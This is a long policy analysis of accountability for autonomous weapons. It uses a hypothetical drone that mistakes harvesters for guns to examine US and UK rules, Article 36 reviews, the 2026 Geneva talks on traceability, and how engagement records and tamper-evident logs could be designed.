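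Senior officials must then approve the weapon twice, unless the directive exempts it. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval, before formal development. They verify that the design allows for human judgement, that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The second approval, before the weapon enters service, comes from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. This time they look for test results, training, doctrine and a full legal review.

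These officials have the power to stop a weapon, but they are far from the valley and could not know that a farmer would be harvesting wheat there two years later. They can, however, ask where the drone has been tested and restrict it to those conditions.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode
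- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again if they target equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Weapons exempt from review must still meet the design and testing requirements. The harvester drone fits none of the exemptions, since it searches for guns to attack and its operator may lose contact with it. But a programme office in a hurry might count "the guns in that valley" as a specific group that the commander has selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous and exempt it from review. An assessor should therefore ask who decided that a weapon was exempt, and read their reasons.

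In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review, and a waiver at least identifies one person who accepted the risk.

The last duties fall on the people who use the weapon. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it. Commanders must use it in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. A commander who sends a desert-tested drone over wheat fields has probably broken this rule. But she can follow it only if she knows what the tests covered, and the directive doesn't require her to sign anything confirming that she does.

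The revision was still unfinished in late September 2026, so the 2023 text applied. Congress requires the Department of Defense to report any change within 30 days. An investigator needs the version that was in force when each decision was made, and that version may differ between a weapon's approval and its launch.

### "Traceable" in Washington and a named officer in London

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. One is that its systems should be "traceable", which means that relevant personnel must appropriately understand the technology, how engineers developed it and how to operate it. The principle also calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

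The principle therefore combines two requirements that philosophers treat separately. The requirement for understanding resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, but omits its moral half. The requirement for auditable documents is closer to traceability in the ordinary sense. An army could meet the documentation requirement without ensuring understanding if it filed a complete description of the training data that no commander read.

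The British equivalent, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024 to put its own ethical principles into practice. It requires the main organisations within the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how they apply the principles. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and record their assessments.

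Naming an officer is useful because the driver's family, or a parliamentary committee, then knows whom to question. But someone who oversees every AI project in a large organisation is unlikely to know that a particular drone confuses harvesters with guns, and so are the three Americans who approve a weapon. Both arrangements need another named person, closer to the mission, who has read the test results and can stop a launch.

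### Legal reviews and retrained software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while the state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon. The United States never joined the protocol, but its policy requires a legal review of every new weapon.

The protocol doesn't prescribe who conducts the review, what evidence they need or whether the state must publish the result. If the test engineer left the harvester errors out of the test report, the reviewer may have reasoned correctly and in good faith when approving the drone for use over farmland. Reviewers should therefore list the evidence they relied on, so that an investigator can see whether a mistake was legal or factual. They should also put any conditions, such as a ban on summer use over crops,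 where mission planners will find them.

Software that changes after the review is a harder problem. The draft that the GGE on LAWS circulated in December 2025 recommended a further review whenever a modification had a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Delegates were still arguing over this clause in September. According to a United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine called it an important safeguard, and Britain wanted the test to be a "material" impact, a standard that legal reviewers already know. The next day, the United States said it could not accept the clause.

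Part of the problem was that the clause was about whether a modification complied with humanitarian law. As the British delegate pointed out, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, it should have been about whether the modified weapon can still be used lawfully. Brazil recalled that the United States had earlier suggested a better version, which covered changes to the circumstances in which the weapon can be lawfully used. That wording suits the harvester drone well. If retraining makes the drone worse at recognising farm machinery, an army can lawfully use it in fewer places, even though its purpose and target profile are the same.

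The disagreement continued after the session. A week later, France said the agreed text omitted, among other things, legal reviews of modified systems, and the United States said the experts had needed more time to settle when and how to review modifications. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting that prepared the November conference.

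An army can set these duties without waiting for an agreement. If engineers retrain a drone every few weeks, lawyers can't review each version from scratch, but they can approve a set of tests that every version must pass. A version that fails, or that adds a new class of target, goes back to the lawyers. Someone then has to sign for each release, and the signature records which version the lawyers thought they were approving.

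### Limits set by the supplier

The company that builds a drone often knows more about its weaknesses than the army that buys it, and can restrict its use accordingly. It might program the drone not to search over kinds of terrain it wasn't tested on, or it might put that limit in the contract and rely on the army to respect it. A software limit is harder to ignore, but a contract lets the commander exceed the limit in an emergency, provided she can explain why.

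Some limits on a weapon's use are based on evidence, while others are company policy. If a company warns that nobody has tested its drone over standing crops, an army that ignores the warning has no good defense when the drone hits a harvester. A company's requirement that an operator approve each target is more contentious. Governments can fairly object that elected officials and the law should determine how a country fights, rather than a private company. The company can answer that it doesn't have to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Either way, the contract should state whether the army accepted the limit, because otherwise each side may later claim that the other had accepted the risk.

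A supplier can also abuse such limits. Calvert and colleagues found that car manufacturers used warnings to drivers to protect themselves from liability, and an arms company could do the same by declaring nearly every environment untested. A useful limit is specific enough for a commander to plan around, such as "Do not use over cropland between June and September" rather than "performance may vary."

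Commercial secrecy makes a supplier's claims hard to check. At the last formal sitting, Türkiye said that nothing in the UN experts' report should be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. States have understandable reasons for this position, but an official can't responsibly approve a weapon on the company's word alone. If the company won't share the training data, the buyer can insist on a description of what it contains, the full test results, and permission to run its own trials before paying.

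Individual employees may have duties too. IHLYI, a non-governmental group, told the UN experts that international law may apply to the people in the private sector who design, program and test these weapons. It wanted states to require due diligence during research and design instead of considering accountability only after the weapon had been used. In practice, that means the file on the drone should name the engineer who approved the training data as well as the company.

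### Who signs what

These rules can be combined into a set of documents that an assessor can ask to see before a launch.

| Role | What they must do or know | Where the duty comes from | Document | What its absence may show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement official | Specify how people will control the weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Signed requirement | Nobody decided how people would control it. |
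| Engineers and data team | Know what the training data leaves out | US "traceable" principle | Design and data file with known weaknesses | Testers and commanders had no way to learn of a weakness. |
| Supplier | State where the weapon has been tested and what it must not be used for | Contract | List of limits, countersigned by the army | The army may never have received a warning. |
| Test engineer | Test the weapon in realistic conditions and report its errors | Directive 3000.09 | Test report and raw results | Nobody tested it in those conditions, or someone withheld the results. |
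| Legal reviewer | Determine when its use would be unlawful | Article 36 or national policy | Legal opinion with conditions and evidence | The state may have failed to review the weapon. |
| Senior officials | Approve it before development and before it enters service | Directive 3000.09 | Two approvals, or a reasoned exemption or waiver | Nobody with enough authority accepted the risk. |
| Commander | Stay within tested conditions and take precautions | Directive 3000.09 and humanitarian law | Mission approval that compares the trials with the place of attack | She may not have known that the conditions differed. |
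| Operator | Understand the weapon and check its settings | Directive 3000.09, through certified training | Training certificate and pre-launch checklist | He may not have known how to stop it. |

The sources of these duties don't always prescribe the documents. No rule cited here requires an army to countersign its supplier's limits or a commander to compare the trials with the place of attack. Both requirements are worth adding, and the comparison matters more. It needs only a page, listing the terrain, season and objects in the trials beside those in the valley. Even a commander who knows nothing about neural networks would notice that the trials included no farm machinery and that the valley is full of it. The comparison also combines the data team's knowledge with the intelligence officer's.

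A missing document doesn't prove that somebody neglected a duty. It may have been destroyed, or a commander under fire may have compared the conditions in her head. Neglect is more likely if the rules required the document and the unit has one for every other mission. A document can also be false, like the test engineer's report, which is why the raw results belong in the table. A form that an officer signs after the strike is poor evidence of what she understood before it.

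A breach of one of these duties doesn't by itself make anyone a war criminal, although it may support a lesser charge or a claim against the state.

### How traceability entered the Geneva text

Countries without detailed policies of their own might have looked for a model in the UN experts' draft of December 2025, known as the rolling text because the chair kept revising it. Box V, the last of its five numbered boxes, dealt with responsibility. It stated that people and states remain responsible and accountable because neither responsibility nor accountability "can be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, welcomed that sentence in its statement at the March session, *Box V* (2026).

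Box V also set out practical measures for states. They "must" ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. To reduce the risk of unintended engagements, they "should" provide interfaces that people can understand, instructions, and training in what the weapon can and can't do. They "must" also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve breaches of humanitarian law.

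The December text, including Box V, did not mention traceability or record-keeping. A state could have followed the wording of Box V without keeping a log, but its investigators would then have had little evidence to examine.

The chair circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and made it the core of the draft report he issued on 7 July, as he explained in a United Nations transcript of 31 August. In August, the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described paragraph 39(c) of that draft as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate and function. The ICRC wanted states to keep the paragraph, which it thought helped put into practice the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

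Its paper tied predictable and reliable targeting functions to meaningful human control, but did not explain what traceability would add. That was a weakness, because the delegates who met at the end of August didn't agree on what "traceability" meant.

### Who objected, and to what

On 2 September, when the clause was temporarily numbered 40(c), most speakers in the afternoon sitting supported it or asked for small changes. Mexico thought traceability and the related terms provided a basis for human control and accountability. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", so that no state would have to guarantee perfect performance.

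Britain's delegate said that "traceable" is a technical term for the ability to reconstruct an AI system's data, development and decision logic, and generally doesn't refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Britain didn't object to keeping the concept if the text linked it to explainability, but thought it would be clearer to mention only explainability.

The chair presented a revised draft the next morning. According to a United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed concepts of humanitarian law or interpret them in the same way. But the paragraph was very important to many others, so he amended it instead of deleting it. He removed "explainability", the term the British had preferred, and kept "reliability", "predictability" and "traceability". Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted its removal.

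That afternoon, the United States said it had a "more fundamental concern" with paragraph 39(c), particularly its terminology, and would prefer to delete it, though it was willing to work with the concepts. Israel also supported deletion. It singled out the word "traceable" and said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to compliance with humanitarian law. Türkiye asked only for a qualifier before "predictable", because nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns or in a human operator.

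Pakistan made the strongest case for keeping the clause. It accepted that absolute predictability was impossible and was open to qualifiers, but could not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru also defended the paragraph or its main concepts, and several offered to adjust the language. Six delegations were still waiting to speak when the chair set the paragraph aside for later.

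At the end of the last formal sitting recorded on 4 September, the chair proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the parties to meet in another room that evening to finish the report. Those talks were closed, and Human Rights Watch reported that all four terms had been removed by the time they ended. It blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text as a whole, but did not attribute this deletion to any one of them.

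The United States and Israel openly sought to delete paragraph 39(c), and Israel objected most specifically to traceability. Russia's only proposal on paragraph 39 that afternoon was to shorten the clause on testing. No transcript shows who insisted on the deletion in the final hours, or whether the United States had found a wording it could accept. Because the experts decided by consensus, one state's insistence would have been enough to remove the paragraph.

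### Was the deletion a mistake?

The best argument for the deletion is that delegates meant different things by "traceability". Pakistan linked it to holding people accountable, while Britain meant reconstructing data and software. A state that followed the British reading could store every version of the drone's software and every image it processed, but keep no record of why the commander sent it over farmland. The state could then claim, with some justification, that the weapon was traceable. Keeping the word without defining it would only have postponed the dispute until after someone had been killed.

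The United States also wanted paragraphs 39 to 41 to state their purpose, which it took to be compliance with humanitarian law. The request is fair because the document mixes existing duties with new recommendations. Pakistan and Ireland were open to the request. Switzerland replied that the paragraph only said what states "should" do, so it could reasonably recommend measures that were useful for other purposes as well.

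Some of the content of the deleted paragraph 39(c) survived elsewhere in the text. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, had pointed out that other paragraphs already covered most of the disputed qualities. For example, the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already requires some predictability. The chair later told the preparatory meeting that the agreed measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. But Utrecht thought the rest of the text perhaps covered traceability least, so the deletion weakened coverage of traceability more than of the other qualities.

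The complaint about vagueness is also less persuasive because observers had offered ways to fix it. Nottingham University proposed defining traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors" of the weapons. Utrecht suggested dropping the word and adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how the weapons had functioned. Utrecht's solution seems better, because officials can check whether a log exists more easily than they can agree on whether a weapon is traceable.

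The objection to the terminology is especially awkward coming from the United States, because the Pentagon had used "traceable" as a principle for six years. The Pentagon can interpret its own principle as it likes, whereas other governments would interpret an international text and might accuse the United States of breaching it. That risk is a reason to define the word rather than object to it, and the American definition of 2020 was available.

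The paragraph on investigations was becoming weaker at the same time. Under the December wording, states "must" have mechanisms for investigation, reporting and appropriate action. The draft of 3 September no longer listed those tasks, and the British delegate noticed that the sentence now seemed to lack an object. The chair said he had kept only the essence to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. The United States then asked to replace "must" with "need to" because it did not consider the sentence an existing legal obligation, and Russia proposed "are encouraged to". Panama wanted to keep "must".

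On balance, deleting an undefined word did little harm, but leaving the text without a clear recommendation to keep records did more. The deletion mainly affects governments that have no such policy and might have copied one from the Geneva text. It doesn't repeal Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 or any other national rule.

Even the proposals from Nottingham and Utrecht covered only the weapon's behaviour and would not have required anyone to record what the people around it knew and decided. In the harvester case, a log of inputs and outputs would show that the drone classified a harvester as a gun, but not that the commander had never received the trial results.

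### The next mandate

The experts recommended that states use the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, to endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting in September, governments disagreed about what should come next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate, arguing that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. South Africa agreed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and preferred further talks. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, with subgroups on specific legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

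Under their last mandate, the experts were to produce only elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature. A mandate to negotiate would go further, but any state could block it under the recommended consensus rule.

Traceability may come back in later talks. Ireland had said the list of elements was not exhaustive and states could add missing concepts later, and France had said experts still had to work out how to implement accountability in practice. Negotiators who want to revive the idea would do better to propose a specific duty than to restore the adjective. They could require a state to keep, for each use of an autonomous weapon, the name of the person who authorised it, the test results and warnings that person had received, and enough data to reconstruct what the weapon did.

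## Recording every decision

An army can start keeping records before an international agreement requires it. It has to decide what to record, and whether to do so for every launch or only after something goes wrong.

### The case for logging every launch

Records are most obviously useful as evidence. Investigators who reach the burnt-out harvester will find scrap metal and a crew with an incentive to remember events in their own favour. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares the logs of an automated system to an aircraft's black box, because independent analysts can use them to reconstruct events, identify causes and assign responsibility. Logs also protect people who did their jobs. A commander who checked that morning's imagery and saw empty fields can prove it if the army stored the image and the time she opened it.

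An army can learn from its logs too, but only if it keeps those from uneventful missions. Suppose the drone has flown 400 missions over wheat without hitting a harvester, but in 30 of them it nearly matched one to its target profile. Engineers who see those logs can fix the problem before anyone dies. If the army saved only the logs of bad strikes, nobody would notice the problem until a driver was dead or be able to calculate an error rate, which requires counting the missions that went well. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of commercial aviation's outstanding safety record to air accident investigation.

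The driver's family needs records to seek redress, since a claim against the state depends partly on what its army knew. This gives the army a motive to keep no records, because a record that proves a failure to take precautions is more dangerous to the state than having no record. The duty to log should therefore apply to every launch, before anyone knows how the mission will end.

Deterrence is the most speculative benefit. An officer who expects a stranger to read her reasons may think harder about them, but she may also learn to write what reviewers like. Longo observes that review practices shape how operators expect to be judged later. Any deterrent effect also depends on somebody reading the logs, so an army should pick some uneventful missions at random each month and question the people involved.

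### What goes into the record

An engagement record is the linked set of log entries and documents that lets investigators reconstruct one engagement. It needs at least the eight fields below. The last column shows which fields are relevant to technical understanding of the weapon and which to moral judgement about using it.

| Field | Contents | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | The version number and a digital fingerprint of the files on the drone that flew | Technical understanding |
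| Test results relied on | The trial report and raw results, the conditions and known errors, and who read them and when | Technical understanding |
| Mission limits | The search area, duration and target profile, and who set each of them | Both |
| Sensor inputs | The images and readings behind each match, with the time and position | Technical understanding |
| Classification and confidence | The label, the score, the score needed to attack, and the objects the drone passed over | Technical understanding |
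| Human prompts and responses | What the screen showed, what the person did, and when | Both |
| Abort options | Whether anyone could still stop the attack, until what time, and whether they tried | Both |
| Reason for authorising | Why the attack was worth the risk to civilians, in the authoriser's own words | Moral judgement |

The version field needs a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, because engineers sometimes change software without changing the version number. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person, and treating a military mission plan as a legal instrument that software evaluates while the system runs. That could stop a drone from leaving its assigned area, but an army can get most of the evidential benefit by storing the fingerprints of the approved version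 and the version that flew side by side.

A drone's network can give a high confidence score to an object unlike anything in its training data, so a score of 0.93 doesn't mean that the drone is right 93 per cent of the time. The score is more informative if the log also records the threshold for attack and the objects the drone rejected. If the drone rejected two harvesters before it attacked a third, for example, engineers can compare the three pictures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers of AI agents in general log rejected plans as well as inputs and outputs.

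The field for prompts and responses has to record more than button presses. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, errors and model versions are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. For example, the entry "operator did not abort" could mean that the operator studied the display and was satisfied, or that the screen had frozen.

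Small timing errors can also make this field unreliable. If the operator's console runs three seconds ahead of the drone's clock and he presses abort one second before impact, the combined log will show the abort two seconds after impact. The army should synchronise the clocks before launch and store the time from both clocks for each entry.

The abort field should show whether the link needed to send an abort command was working at the time, not just that the designers provided a button. When Nayak and colleagues score how well a state can override a cyber weapon, they give only half marks if the abort command needs a channel that may be unavailable in operation.

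The reason for authorising is the field that armies are most likely to treat as a formality. An investigator can learn almost nothing from "Valid military objective". A useful entry might read: "Two guns in this valley shelled the town last night. Imagery from 06:10 shows nobody in the western fields, so I have limited the search to those." The commander may be lying or mistaken, but she has made claims that somebody can check against the image, the time and the map. She has to write the entry before the launch, when she doesn't yet know what she might need to excuse.

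The names in a decision record matter as much as its other contents. The tracing condition requires one person with both technical and moral understanding. Nobody in the record meets it if only the test engineer is named in the technical fields and only the commander in the moral ones. The commander's name should therefore appear beside the test results as well as beside the reason for the decision.

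### Recorders that already exist

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. According to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), the early ones stored little more than the time, navigation data and the movement of the controls, while modern ones record over 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings. Airliners also carry a separate recorder for cockpit conversation, which often reveals what the pilots believed was happening. Armies could cheaply do the same by recording the voices in the control room, because a remark such as "that looks like a tractor" is better evidence of what an operator believed than any form he fills in later.

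Road vehicles have simpler devices called event data recorders, and the engineering body IEEE has had a standard for them since 2004. They worked poorly for driverless cars. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that companies often gave investigators the data voluntarily, but the data showed only what had gone wrong, not why. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) says that cybersecurity rules for vehicles already require end-to-end traceability of their software, while robots and drones have no equivalent. It predicts that the first such requirement for them will come only after an incident forces it.

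The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues have proposed an "ethical black box" for robots that deal directly with people. Under their 2022 draft standard, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, which is worth copying because it keeps the recorder from interfering with the robot. The standard also requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, but the robot's decisions and the reasons for them are optional fields. Once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. Overwriting may be fine for a robot in a care home, but a drone that flies a second mission could erase the evidence of the first. A weapon's recorder should lock its contents after any use of force until someone has copied them.

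Even with a good recorder, investigators need practice using its data. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident in which a volunteer wore a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed him and the witnesses, then considered their testimony alongside the black box data to determine what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. An army could stage a similar investigation of a simulated wrong strike before it fields a drone, and would probably discover that its record lacks something its investigators need.

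IEEE 7001, a standard published in 2021, sets levels of transparency for different groups. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, these are the levels for accident investigators, and each includes those below it:

1. The robot has a device that records the situation around it.
2. It keeps a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions.
3. The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions.
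4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers supply tools for visualising the log.

In the draft's examples, an imaginary robot teddy bear reaches level 2 and an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner needs level 3. The company that makes the cleaner considers level 4 unnecessary because the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A weapon that chooses its own targets should meet a higher level than the vacuum cleaner, though level 4 is hard to reach with a neural network.

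The closest legal model is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs of certain biometric systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a database, must at least record the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A drone that compares images with a target profile does much the same thing, so its logs could easily record the same four items. The Act exempts exclusively military systems, and the duty takes effect for civilian ones only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

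| Model | Machine's inputs | Machine's decisions | People | People's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Yes | Autopilot settings | Control movements | No |
| Vehicle event data recorder | Some | No | Control movements | No |
| Ethical black box (2022 draft) | Optional | Optional, with reasons | Name of a responsible person | No |
| IEEE 7001 draft, level 4 | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Commands | No |
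| Article 12, biometric minimum | Those that led to a match | Matches | Names of those who verified results | No |

None of these models requires a person to state why they acted. This makes sense for a car or a care robot, whose users rarely have to justify killing someone, but an army needs more than a recorder that meets a civilian standard.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposes a closer military design. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to ban autonomous weapons and needed a way to prove that a person had chosen each target of a remotely operated weapon. Their record would contain the video the operator saw, a second video showing his hands on the controls, his commands, and codes identifying him and his commander. The codes might be stored in physical keys that the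 weapon needs in order to work. They admit that proving who gave a command is difficult, and a sergeant who borrowed a colonel's key would defeat the system. An army that does use autonomous weapons could apply the same design to the decision to launch, adding the commander's reasons to the record.

### Chaining the entries together

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log. A hash chain makes such editing detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. If anyone changes even one bit of the file, the fingerprint changes, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry together with the previous entry's fingerprint:

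fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose the log of the harvester strike has 200 entries, and entry 120 shows that the drone classified the harvester as a gun with a score of 0.71, below the threshold. An officer changes the score to 0.97. The fingerprint of entry 120 no longer matches its contents. If he recalculates it, the fingerprint of entry 121 no longer matches, because it depends on the fingerprint of entry 120. He would have to recalculate every fingerprint through entry 200.

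A forger could recalculate all the fingerprints from 120 to 200 in a fraction of a second on a laptop. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone the forger can't influence already holds the final fingerprint. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes, so it is easy to send.

Hash chains are used or offered for recording other kinds of automated decisions. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveys more than 25 logging formats. In one of them, each record includes the version of the policy in force, a hash of the system's state, whether the system permitted, deferred or denied the action, a time stamp, and a pointer to the previous record's hash. The ethical black box instead ends each record with a non-cryptographic checksum. This would reveal accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new checksum.

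A hash chain can't stop someone from recording a lie. If the test engineer leaves the harvester errors out of her report, the chain will preserve the false report unchanged. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, though engineers can make gaps visible by numbering the entries and having the drone write one every few seconds even when nothing happens. If an officer deletes the end of the log, the shorter chain is still valid, so the deletion can go undetected unless an outsider holds a later fingerprint. If he destroys the whole log, the outsider can prove that a record once existed but not what was in it.

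### When the weapon explodes

Many of these weapons, including the harvester drone, destroy themselves when they hit. Any data the drone hasn't transmitted by then is probably lost, so the record needs to be small enough to send before impact.

Suppose each of the 200 log entries takes up 2 kB and the drone has a slow radio link of 64 kbit/s. The whole log is 0.4 MB, or 3,200 kbit, and takes 50 seconds to send. The drone also films its 30-minute flight at 4 Mbit/s. The video is 7,200 Mbit, or 900 MB, and would take a little over 31 hours to send over the same link.

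So the drone can send its log but not its film. It has to send each log entry as it writes it, because once it has found a target it may have only four seconds left, too little time to send the whole log. Each entry takes a quarter of a second to send, and all 200, spread over half an hour, use less than 3 per cent of the link. When the drone matches the harvester to its target profile, it can send the label and score in a quarter of a second and then a 20 kB still image in another two and a half seconds. An investigator would then have at least one image of what the drone attacked.

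Without such a rule, the army would end up with the wrong recordings, because drones that find nothing fly home with their full video, while the explosion destroys the video on drones that kill someone. A faster data link would help, but it costs more and makes the drone easier for the enemy to detect. A hardened memory chip might survive the explosion, but it would be left in enemy territory. Storing a cryptographic hash of the video would not help either, because there would be no video left to compare it with.

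*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) updates the 2013 scheme so that a remotely operated weapon that destroys itself would immediately send the control station its data from before the attack. Altmann adds that rules for such weapons still have to be worked out.

The most difficult case is when jamming cuts a drone's link and it attacks anyway, because its last log entries are destroyed with it. An army could program the drone to stop attacking when it can't report, but the enemy could then stop every drone by jamming it, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for buying autonomous weapons. A more realistic rule is for commanders to decide before each launch whether the mission may continue without a link, and to record why. They might allow this over open sea but not over farmland.

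A lost link does much less damage to the moral side of the record, because people set the limits, read the test results and gave their reasons before the launch, and the record of this stays on a computer at the launch site. An army that loses contact with a drone may have no way to know what its camera recorded, but the lost link doesn't excuse the army from explaining why the commander sent it.

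### Why did the network see a gun?

Even a perfect log would not make the drone's neural network less opaque. Engineers could store the output of every artificial neuron for every frame and still have billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists such opacity among the risks of AI-enabled weapons.

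*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discusses machines with an "ethical governor", a component that checks possible actions against moral criteria. The paper recommends recording the governor's internal states so that an investigator can discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This works when the governor follows steps that people wrote and can read, but the harvester drone's image recognition has no such steps.

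Software can try to explain a network's output afterward, commonly by drawing a heat map over the picture to show which parts most influenced the result. If the map highlights the harvester's unloading pipe, an engineer has a good lead. But such maps can mislead. In 2018 the computer scientist Julius Adebayo and his colleagues tested several methods of making them by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. Some methods produced much the same map as before, so those maps can't have shown what the network had learned.

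The group that drafted IEEE 7001 disagreed over whether investigators need a plain log or an explanation. Winfield and colleagues report the concern that an explanation, as the system's own interpretation of events, may introduce errors or bias. They also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. A heat map on the operator's screen could have this effect, since a bright patch over a long tube looks like evidence that the object is a gun.

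Investigators will usually learn more by running the drone's software again. With the exact version and the original image, they can check that it still labels the harvester a gun, then edit out the unloading pipe or the dust and see whether the label changes. Each edit tests a possible cause, but only for that image. If they have only the compressed picture the drone sent in its last seconds, the software may not produce the same result, so they may have to fly a similar drone over a similar harvester.

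This leaves some uncertainty about the machine, but it harms accountability less than people often suppose. The family wants to know why the army trusted the network to operate over their fields, and the people who made that decision can answer even if nobody can explain the network.

### Capture, secrecy and cost

Soldiers have good reasons to dislike a weapon that keeps records. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that investigators can recover flight logs, altitude data, images and video from downed drones. The enemy can recover the same data and might use it to locate the launch site. This is one reason military drones may carry encryption or self-destruct devices, both of which also obstruct outside investigators.

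Encryption is the better choice for accountability, because it keeps the evidence intact for those who hold the key. The drone can carry a key that only encrypts entries, while the key that decrypts them stays at headquarters. *Decision Trace Schema* also lists an older design by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. Their logging machine replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so someone who captures the machine can't read earlier entries or alter them undetected. An enemy who recovers a working drone already has its sensors and software, and an encrypted log adds little to that.

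Secrecy is a stronger objection when the record leaves the drone, since the full file reveals tactics, the weapon's weaknesses and the quality of the army's intelligence. But not everyone who needs the record needs all of it, or needs it at once. An army could set access rules like these:

- The unit and the engineers see the technical fields within a day, so that the next crew can avoid the same error.
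- Investigators from outside the unit's chain of command see everything and can question anyone named in the file.
- A parliamentary committee with security clearance receives a summary and can call the people who wrote it.
- The victims' families receive an account of what happened, without details that would help the enemy.

Altmann would let states delay handing over the original data until releasing it would no longer affect the fighting. He thinks the delay could be months but probably not much longer than a year. That seems reasonable if somebody other than the army enforces the deadline, since an army that could extend it would probably keep extending it.

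Altmann argues that his scheme would add very little to the price of remotely operated weapons, because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks and the hashing software exists. He may be too optimistic about the cheapest drones. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million, and if a better radio added $50 to each, a million would cost $50 million more. Storage is not an obstacle, since a million logs of 0.4 MB come to 400 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

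People's time is the greater burden. A commander who authorises 100 launches a day and spends three minutes recording her reasons for each will spend five hours a day writing. She could give one reason for a group of launches with the same targets, place and conditions, as long as the group isn't so broad that the reason becomes meaningless. If she doesn't have time even for that, she probably isn't giving the launches much thought.

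### False comfort and the suspect who keeps the evidence

An extensive record can reassure people who should be worried. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* points out that automatically generated evidence is only an input to an audit, which needs its own authority, independence and power to correct problems. If the same reason is recorded word for word for 300 launches in a row, that is good evidence that nobody was thinking about the decisions.

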